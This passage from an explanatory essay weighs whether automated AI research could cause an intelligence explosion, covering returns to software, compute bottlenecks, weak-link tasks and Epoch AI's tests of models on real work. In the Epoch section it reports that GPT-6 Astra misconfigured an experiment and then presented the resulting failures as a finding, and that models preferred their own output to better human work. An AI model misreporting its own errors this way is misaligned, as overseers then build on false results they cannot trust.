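Other omissions may make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They leave out later improvements, such as further training on particular skills (part of "post-training"), better prompts, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved results in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would. Because these gains multiply those from pretraining, Forethought's March report suggests that counting them, along with methods that let models think faster, could as much as double r. The August report raises r by 45%.

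This is a strong reason to think that measurements understate software progress, but the effect on r is less certain. A single fivefold gain raises the level of software once, and r rises only if such gains continue. Research effort should also include the people who work on post-training. If their number has grown faster than the rest of the field, including them increases the denominator of r too.

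Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate. Progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, an average over earlier years understates recent progress, though research effort has also been growing quickly.

The largest possible correction is for capability, because smarter AI researchers may help more than additional ones. This is the reason for the doubling in Forethought's August estimate. Ho and Whitfill agree that returns to intelligence in research might be very high, but add that a model of rising intelligence should also measure past progress in units of intelligence. Measured that way, AI has plausibly improved much more slowly than its efficiency figures imply, which would lower r. Few data exist on how much more research a smarter AI can do, so it is hard to say which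 effect is larger.

### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical work on the same historical data would add little. Researchers, chips, data and algorithms always improved together, so no formula can reliably separate their effects. An experiment can change one of them and hold the others fixed.

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Existing studies compare published models, which differ in data, algorithms and much else. Researchers could instead train models with old and new algorithms, each on old and new data, and see which change matters more. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would think a software-driven explosion less likely. However, AI can also improve data, for instance by filtering text or generating new problems with checkable answers.

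They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. This would address the central weakness of the historical estimates. If researchers with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, a growing AI workforce could achieve a lot with a fixed supply of chips. If they made far less progress, even a high historical r would be weak evidence for a software feedback loop.

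A third set of experiments would test whether algorithms that do well in small training runs also do well in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could test most of their ideas with little compute. But the final comparison needs a training run as large as those behind the leading models, which only a few companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the question, partly because forecasting an explosion from the results still requires a model, which could be wrong.

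Random budgets can show within months how much computing power matters to researchers today, but β also depends on how quickly good ideas will run out as software improves another hundredfold. Estimating that requires measurements over many doublings, with a good record of what went into each one. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of r require data on how AI companies divide their research spending among staff, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. They want governments to consider making companies report these figures.

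## Could a shortage of computing power hold progress back?

Researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it will improve an AI model, and tests need chips. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 tests a week and replaces its 1,000 human researchers with a million AI ones. Each researcher's share falls from one test a week to one every 19 years. The AIs can use the time to plan better tests, but planning can replace only some of the testing, and later improvements take more tests because ideas get harder to find.

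In the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls a compute shortage the best objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion, then argues against it. The disagreement is mostly about how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

### A ceiling on research output

Economists usually describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

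F = [αK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If we measure K, L and F as multiples of their present values, all three start at 1.

Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains. Output then approaches a ceiling:

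F_max = α^(−σ/(1−σ))

In a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution σ between compute (K) and research labour (L), adding labour while compute is fixed can raise output only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1. With a compute weight of one half and K and L starting equal, that ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting output. At σ = 0.5 the function simplifies to 2/(1/K + 1/L), so ten times as much labour raises output 1.8-fold and unlimited labour only doubles it. At σ = 1 the function becomes K^α L^(1−α), where α is the compute weight, and output has no ceiling as labour grows.

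| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

A tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results in every row, so a modest expansion of the workforce would reveal little about σ. But raising σ from 0.83 to 0.91 makes the ceiling 32 times higher. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill do in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.83 from 32 to 7.6.

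Once research output reaches its ceiling, progress slows again because ideas keep getting harder to find. In Jones's law, the growth rate of software is proportional to F^λ A^(−β), so it returns to its starting value when software has improved by a factor of F^r. If σ is 0.71, r is 1.3 and unlimited labour arrives all at once, software improves about 9.5-fold before progress returns to its old pace. This fits a claim by researchers at Epoch AI that a σ of about 0.7 would end an explosion after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. With σ at 0.83, the gain would be about 90-fold.

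Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for self-sustaining acceleration when the number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, the threshold is still r = 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−α), which is 2 when the two inputs have equal weight and 3 when compute has two-thirds of the weight. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find that implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

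### Estimates from other industries

Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, according to Forethought. With equal weights, these values would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times its present pace. The usual example is US manufacturing, where a factory that keeps hiring soon runs out of machines for its new workers. One study put σ for labour and capital there at 0.7.

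Davidson gives several reasons to distrust the comparison with AI research. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes about twofold, whereas a software feedback loop could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Most of the studies also cover short periods. Over longer ones σ seems to be closer to 1, and Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A human industry might need decades to do that, but AI researchers that think very fast might reorganise their work in weeks.

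The studies also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median guess was six times. With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, even unlimited labour would speed up progress only 5.7-fold, so if the guess is right and the weights are equal, σ must be higher than 0.71. But this is a guess by eight people, none of whom has seen such a company.

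Davidson's estimate rests on a similar intuition. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because trillions of superhuman researchers could design better experiments, end failing ones early and optimise all of a laboratory's software. That would put σ between 0.83 and 1. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling.

From this range, Davidson concludes that a shortage of chips would make little difference until the AI workforce is about 100,000 times larger than the human one. The formula suggests an earlier effect, since with 1,000 times the labour, output is 10 at σ = 0.83 and 32 at σ = 1, a threefold gap. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

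### Estimates from AI developers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself, using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research it wants to do. If so, its response to prices shows how well one can replace the other. If the price of computing power halves relative to the cost of staff, a company with σ = 0.5 buys 1.4 times as much computing power per employee, and computing power's share of spending falls. With σ = 2, it buys four times as much, and the share rises.

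They tried two versions of the model. In the first, the inputs are staff and raw computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. In the second, the inputs are staff and near-frontier experiments (those whose size keeps pace with the largest training runs), and the estimate is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

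Both results come from the same data on prices and spending. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, yet its share of spending rose, as would be expected if it could replace staff. But frontier training runs grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

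The data are thin. The staff counts include people who do no research, some wages come from job advertisements, and Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each company used. The weakest figure is for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs, though the two figures may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but the estimate would be affected if the true ratio changed over time.

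The assumption weakens the second version most, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, since research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute. Once this shared term cancels, the estimate of σ depends on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute, and the data include no count of the experiments anyone ran.

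This also weakens their main argument against the first version. They point out that if raw computing power were the right input, controlling for training compute should not change the estimate, but it changes the estimate drastically. However, any error in the training figures also appears on both sides, so the control could shift the estimate even if the first version were correct.

The two versions still give contrasting estimates when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024, use only DeepMind or start in 2020. But calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, though the estimate moves from above the threshold of 1 to below it. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300. The study therefore barely narrows the range for σ. It is more useful for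 showing that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

### Must experiments grow with the models?

If they don't, better software can relieve the shortage of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the value of σ. This removes the ceiling and returns the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration to r = 1. Forethought considers this decisive against the economists' version of the objection, which assumes that one essential input stays fixed.

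The reply fails if useful experiments have to stay near frontier size. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments, each using 1% as much as its largest training run. It then finds an algorithm that is twice as efficient and uses it to train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. An experiment at 1% of that scale uses as much compute as before, so the laboratory can still run only 100.

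The laboratory could instead stop making its largest model more capable. The model and each experiment would then need half the compute, so the laboratory could run 200 experiments. But it would gain only more AI researchers of the same ability, which is Ord's labour explosion. This might still be a good strategy if the larger workforce later found a way to build something much more capable.

Better extrapolation could also ease a shortage of computing power. If researchers can predict from a run at a thousandth of frontier scale how an idea will perform at full scale, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model and note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that each generation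 could learn from smaller runs, relative to the frontier, than the last.

Gundlach and colleagues identified innovations whose benefits depend on scale, which gives some reason to doubt that small experiments could substitute for large ones. Someone who tested the transformer only at small scale would have underrated it. A series of small runs of increasing size might have revealed the trend, but a researcher has to know which ideas are worth testing this way.

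Davidson makes a historical argument against a compute bottleneck. Over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. A reader of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum copy of the note, replied that an individual company could have kept its number of experiments steady by raising its budget for them as fast as its budget for training. Davidson thought that companies had expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute, but was not confident. Without figures from the companies, the argument is suggestive at best.

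Laboratories can also choose their experiments better. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems do this and scores them by a "compute multiplier". In one set-up, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often used the time to predict numerical results and list conditions for stopping a run early. Across four set-ups, its multiplier rose with the amount of thinking. This is direct evidence that thought can partly replace experiments, though it comes from one model and doesn't show how far the gains would continue.

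AI researchers run on chips, so a laboratory has to divide its chips between AI researchers and experiments. Davidson mentions an extreme case in which an unlimited number of AI researchers do an experiment's arithmetic themselves and need no experiment compute. But working through the arithmetic in words would take vastly more chips than running the experiment. Cunningham and colleagues list inference compute as a possible bottleneck, separate from experiment compute and training compute. Tadepalli models only inference compute and leaves the division of chips between uses to later research.

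### Are laboratories short of chips or of researchers?

The ceilings in the table are multiples of today's pace, so they depend on which input is scarce today. Extra researchers would help much more than the equal-weights formula implies if laboratories had more chips than their staff could use, and less if researchers already spent most of their time waiting for chips.

In the same forum discussion, one commenter argued that σ cannot be low, given how inputs to AI research have grown. Compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the human workforce at the frontier had grown perhaps 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If researchers and chips could not replace each other, labour should have become a severe bottleneck long ago and extra chips should be nearly worthless. Davidson found this compelling and became more confident that σ is above 0.83. But the argument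 is much weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown in the same way. Another reply was that chips had also become far cheaper relative to staff. Companies will buy more of whatever becomes cheaper unless the two are perfect complements, so the change in quantities is weak evidence about σ without the change in prices.

The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but a staff that thinks a tenth as fast and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. This company might make progress ten times more slowly. By symmetry, a staff that thinks ten times faster and is made up entirely of top researchers should make progress about ten times faster, or more. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better labour ran out at exactly the level of today's employees.

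Davidson offered a possible defence of the claim that chips are a bottleneck. The slow staff would not ask for more chips, because they could not use the ones they had, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more, so real laboratories may already be near the point where a shortage of chips starts to limit progress. This need not be a coincidence, since companies that spend sensibly buy more of whichever input is scarcer until neither is in obvious surplus. But Davidson doubted that more chips would be useless to the slow staff, who could run automated searches over many designs.

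Davidson thought both inputs were scarce. Companies pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers want more compute, which is why he gave the two equal weight. Others in the discussion were unsure what salaries prove. A famous researcher may attract investors, and a small lead in AI can bring large profits, so a company might pay a fortune for someone who speeds up research only slightly. One participant instead suspected that companies spend too little on staff out of habit.

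Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* claims that laboratories are short of chips, not researchers. It quotes a member of Google's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Taken literally, this gives compute a weight of about 0.7. If σ is 1, ten times as many researchers would then only double the pace, and 1,000 times as many would raise it about eightfold. The 0.7 rests on a single offhand guess, but it is close to the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill derived from spending.

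Some AI systems that do research have been limited more by skill than by computing power. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, published in May 2026, tested agents that carry out a research project and write the paper. When the study reran eight topics on much faster chips, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the papers' average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that the agent's weak experiment design held it back. This is weak evidence about a fully automated laboratory, because AI researchers will find uses for more chips as they get better at designing experiments.

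### Could AI make more chips?

The objection assumes a fixed stock of chips. Over a longer period, AI could help increase it by designing better chips (the chip technology loop) and helping to make more of them (the chip production loop). Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. However, the chip loops need much more time than the software loop.

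*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software and hardware research together with the rest of the economy. In the model, automation creates two kinds of feedback. Better technology in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research and more computing power. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the combined feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

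Their condition can be expressed in money. Suppose the economy spends a dollar on running AI, and the work eventually adds 90 cents to output. If people reinvest the 90 cents, they get 81 cents, then 73, and the gains shrink toward zero. If each dollar instead adds $1.10, the gains grow with every round. Which case applies depends on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each technology, and how many tasks AI has taken over in each sector.

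Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that, using existing estimates for these quantities, automating just 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough. Automating hardware research has an especially large effect because past research on chips has had unusually high returns. In another calculation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

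These figures do not resolve the compute objection, because the model assumes a σ of 1 between the tasks that AI does and those that people do, which rules out a ceiling. Davidson and colleagues say they consider such bottlenecks important. With σ below 1, more AI workers would add less and less to output, and growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough to compensate. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity.

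Building chip factories and data centres is also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. One developer planned to expand a data centre in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. AI might shorten these times, but the software loop requires no construction.

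Even if compute were a hard bottleneck, a growing supply of chips would keep software progress going. If AI labour is abundant and experiment compute sets the pace, Jones's law implies that software doubles r times for each doubling of experiment compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. If experiment compute kept growing at that rate and r were 1, software would also double every seven months. That growth would be fast but steady, and it would accelerate only if the growth in the supply of chips accelerated too.

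## Could tasks that AI cannot do hold progress back?

A laboratory with plenty of chips could still be held up by tasks that only people can do. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI can do nine weeks of the work almost instantly. If the remaining week still needs a human, the project goes about ten times faster, and making the AI another thousand times faster saves almost no time. If AI can do only six weeks of the work, the project can never go more than 2.5 times faster, however fast the AI is.

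When some kinds of work improve quickly, the kinds that improve slowly take up a growing share of the total time and cost. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019. They argued that bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on growth, though growth could explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

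Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and look for their effect in US history. They calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had still improved as they did, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the growth therefore depended on giving machines more tasks. The figure relies on what the paper calls a heroic measurement, because ChatGPT's research tool estimated which tasks businesses automated in which year.

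Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has in the past, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only when the last weak links are automated. These dates are for an economy that includes a lot of physical work. AI research happens mostly on computers, so its weak links could be automated much sooner.

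In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example of a weak link in research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward, because breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system, even if it were not good enough at research to speed up AI progress.

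### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli builds weak links into a model of AI research. The usual version of Jones's law counts all researchers in the same unit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher alive. Tadepalli instead divides research into many essential tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of inference compute. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of inference compute fixed.

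Let L be the number of human researchers and h the share of tasks that only humans can do. However much AI labour the laboratory has, its research output cannot exceed

R_max = L / h^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, so h is 0.1. All the humans move to the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human work. If σ is 0, output can rise only tenfold. If σ is 0.61, abundant AI work on the other tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work, which raises the ceiling by a further factor of 37, to about 370 times what the humans could do alone.

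| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.61 | At σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 95% | 20 | 2,200 | 45 million |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 | 580 billion |

The ceiling assumes unlimited AI labour. If 90% of tasks are automated, σ is 0.61 and AI labour equals 100 times the human workforce, output is 68 times what it would be without AI. Increasing AI labour to 1,000 times the human workforce raises this to about 210 times. At σ = 0.83, the laboratory would run out of AI labour long before it reached most of the ceilings in the table.

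Tadepalli uses 0.61 as the central value of σ and 0 to 0.83 as the range. Nobody has estimated σ for human and AI researchers, so the central value comes from Epoch AI's model of automation in the whole economy. The difference between a tenfold and a 370-fold ceiling therefore depends on a value taken from outside AI research.

The table also shows why efficiency gains alone cannot sustain acceleration. If AI gets cheaper to run but learns no new tasks, output approaches a fixed limit while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows.

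Capability gains alone also fail, because they don't increase the amount of AI labour. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough inference compute to do the work of 5,000 more. As AI learns new tasks, the same AI labour has to cover more of them. Total output can never exceed that of 6,000 researchers, and once AI can do five-sixths of the tasks, learning the rest adds nothing. With a workforce of fixed size, the laboratory's progress then gradually slows as new ideas get harder to find.

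Acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling. Tadepalli calls the number of times AI labour doubles the "efficiency returns" and the number of times the ceiling doubles the "capability returns", so both must be above 1.

Full automation is not necessary. The human share of tasks never reaches zero in this model, but it can shrink fast enough to keep raising the ceiling on progress, much as in the economy-wide model of Davidson and colleagues.

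The figure for efficiency returns is Tadepalli's r of 1.07, estimated mainly from the cost of running AI. The central estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At these central values, doubling research effort multiplies AI labour by 2.1 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. Both conditions hold, but the first only barely, since cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would end the acceleration.

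To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew values for six inputs 200,000 times from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7% and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because other reasonable ranges would give a different share.

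Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced self-sustaining acceleration, while 85% did in the fifth with the fastest. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the cost of running AI researchers is a bigger obstacle than the tasks they cannot do. But that conclusion depends on how quickly AI is learning new research tasks, which Tadepalli had to estimate indirectly.

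### From task length to a share of tasks

No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories, but has published only totals. Tadepalli therefore starts from METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to extra training compute.

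Converting a horizon into a share of tasks requires two strong assumptions. The first is that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The second is that the share of research hours in tasks above a given length falls as a power of that length. Tadepalli estimates an exponent of 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the work still left to humans.

METR has measured how long humans take on 96 of the tasks Tadepalli uses, but the exponent is estimated from only the 15 that take longer than four hours. Including every task longer than one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52, which means each doubling of the horizon lets AI do only 30% of the remaining work. A collection of real programming jobs gives an exponent of 1.87, but it contains few long jobs because the developers who supplied them were asked for jobs of at most two hours.

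METR's collection has a similar gap. It includes 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but people have completed and timed only five of them, and the longest measured time is 18.5 hours. METR also built or selected the tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match those of research work. If research contains many tasks that take weeks, the exponent is probably too high, and AI is taking over research more slowly than the model implies.

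The capability condition can still hold when one input is pessimistic. Capability returns are about 1.4 either with an exponent of 0.52 and everything else at its central value, or with σ at 0 and the original exponent. With both changes, returns fall to about 0.5 and the acceleration fails.

I would put less weight on these numbers than on a prior problem: length may not measure difficulty.

A model that can write code for days might still fail to choose well among five possible experiments, even if an experienced researcher could do so in ten minutes. METR's tasks would seldom reveal this weakness, because they are clearly scoped, scored automatically and require little outside context. METR rates each task on 16 features of messy real-world work. The average task has about three, and none has more than eight.

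Suppose that humans must still do 5% of research work however long the horizon becomes. The capability condition then eventually fails, because the ceiling stops rising. But the ceiling would be 20 times human capacity if σ is 0 and about 2,200 times if σ is 0.61. In the second case, the tasks left to humans would stop the acceleration only after research output had grown enormously.

Under Tadepalli's definitions, an AI that chooses research directions better than any human counts only as more efficient at a task that AI could already do. The model therefore cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgment, and it is not suited to a laboratory that has automated everything.

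### What AI still does badly

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, grading them by the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

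A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI has automated 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected all of these results or sent them back for revision, so a person would still need to find and fix the mistakes. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

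In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit for other models too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automated laboratory that often made such mistakes and didn't catch them would build later experiments on false results.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work,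 a serious weakness in a system that has to judge its own research.

Tadepalli's model would count all these tasks as human-only, even though a draft that meets 82% of the requirements can save a person a lot of time. So the all-or-nothing count understates how much AI helps today. The count could also change suddenly, because many tasks could pass the standard at around the same time. Before the October results, Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

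Epoch AI studies AI but does not build leading models, so these tests are only indirect evidence about work at the companies that do. Another of its tests, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), is closer to that work. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is a demanding test of originality, but it compares AI with only one human invention, which was a published success.

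System cards, the documents in which companies report a model's abilities and risks, show a similar split. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models older than those in Epoch AI's November test. The models generally beat humans who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but seldom solved complex debugging problems. An optimisation problem has a score that shows at once whether a change has helped, while debugging requires someone to work out first what went wrong.

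### Lambert's "lossy" loop

Weaknesses like these are central to Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). Lambert expects AI to become essential to AI research and to bring socially destabilising changes within a few years, but doubts that this will produce an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires models that can keep improving their successors, with larger gains each time and no added friction. Lambert expects friction to undermine all of these conditions, making progress more linear than exponential.

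Part of the friction comes from scale, because more of the work is duplicated or wasted as a laboratory adds agents and computing power. Lambert also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

Lambert's more distinctive argument is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run many experiments to lower a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially in doing so without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent that improves one score can easily miss that damage.

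The best reply is that whether progress accelerates depends on how large the friction is. Jones's law includes both duplicated work (λ) and a complexity brake (β), and progress can still accelerate if λ is larger than β. Lambert gives no estimate that would put the loop below the threshold. Two researchers at METR considered a similar list of obstacles, didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

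The argument about narrow research is harder to dismiss, because it concerns which tasks AI can do at all. Epoch AI's results support Lambert's account of where models are weak, but the argument also depends on those weak areas ceasing to shrink, which the results don't show. A laboratory could also combine automated experiments with human judgment for some time, and the ceilings above suggest that this could make research much faster if σ is not close to zero.

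Lambert's forecast of linear progress also depends on how progress is measured. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen roughly linearly while the computing power behind models has grown exponentially, so steady progress on it would be consistent with exponential growth in efficiency.

### Gains that stall

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate. In their calibration, doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI training, which adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index. Acceleration therefore requires those 4.5 points to at least double the productivity of AI research, a gain of about 15% per point.

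Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, doubling efficiency would make research only about 1.5 times as productive, and the next doubling would take longer. But the 9% relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are a weak guide to the productivity of a whole laboratory. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could pass the threshold later.

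Passing it would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a system and then runs into a part it cannot improve. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power. AI makes the second process 1,000 times more efficient but does not improve the first. The first doubling of efficiency cuts the total computing power needed by a quarter, but the full 1,000-fold improvement cuts it by just under half.

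This bottleneck is in the technology, so it could remain even if AI did every task needed to improve the second process. A spurt can also end because a process is nearly as good as it can get. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip.

Spurts of progress are most likely in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster. Designing a new architecture is harder to automate because a fair test may require a large training run. Rapid gains in the speed of trained models are therefore poor evidence that better architectures will follow.

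Gains can also stall outside research. Cunningham and colleagues show that the narrow skills used to improve algorithms could accelerate while broader abilities did not. This could happen if each doubling of efficiency added less to the broader abilities than the last, perhaps because the data needed to teach them were scarce.

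## How fast and how far could the feedback loop run?

If AI could do every research task and laboratories had enough chips to test its ideas, progress would speed up suddenly at first, as a vast number of AI researchers joined a few thousand human ones. After that, the pace would depend partly on how long each round of improvement took, and progress would eventually reach the limits of how much software can be improved.

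### From millions of researchers to a speed-up

Chan and colleagues estimated that one developer could run 20 million AI researchers by dividing the tokens the developer can generate in a day by the tokens a day of research takes. They adapted the method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

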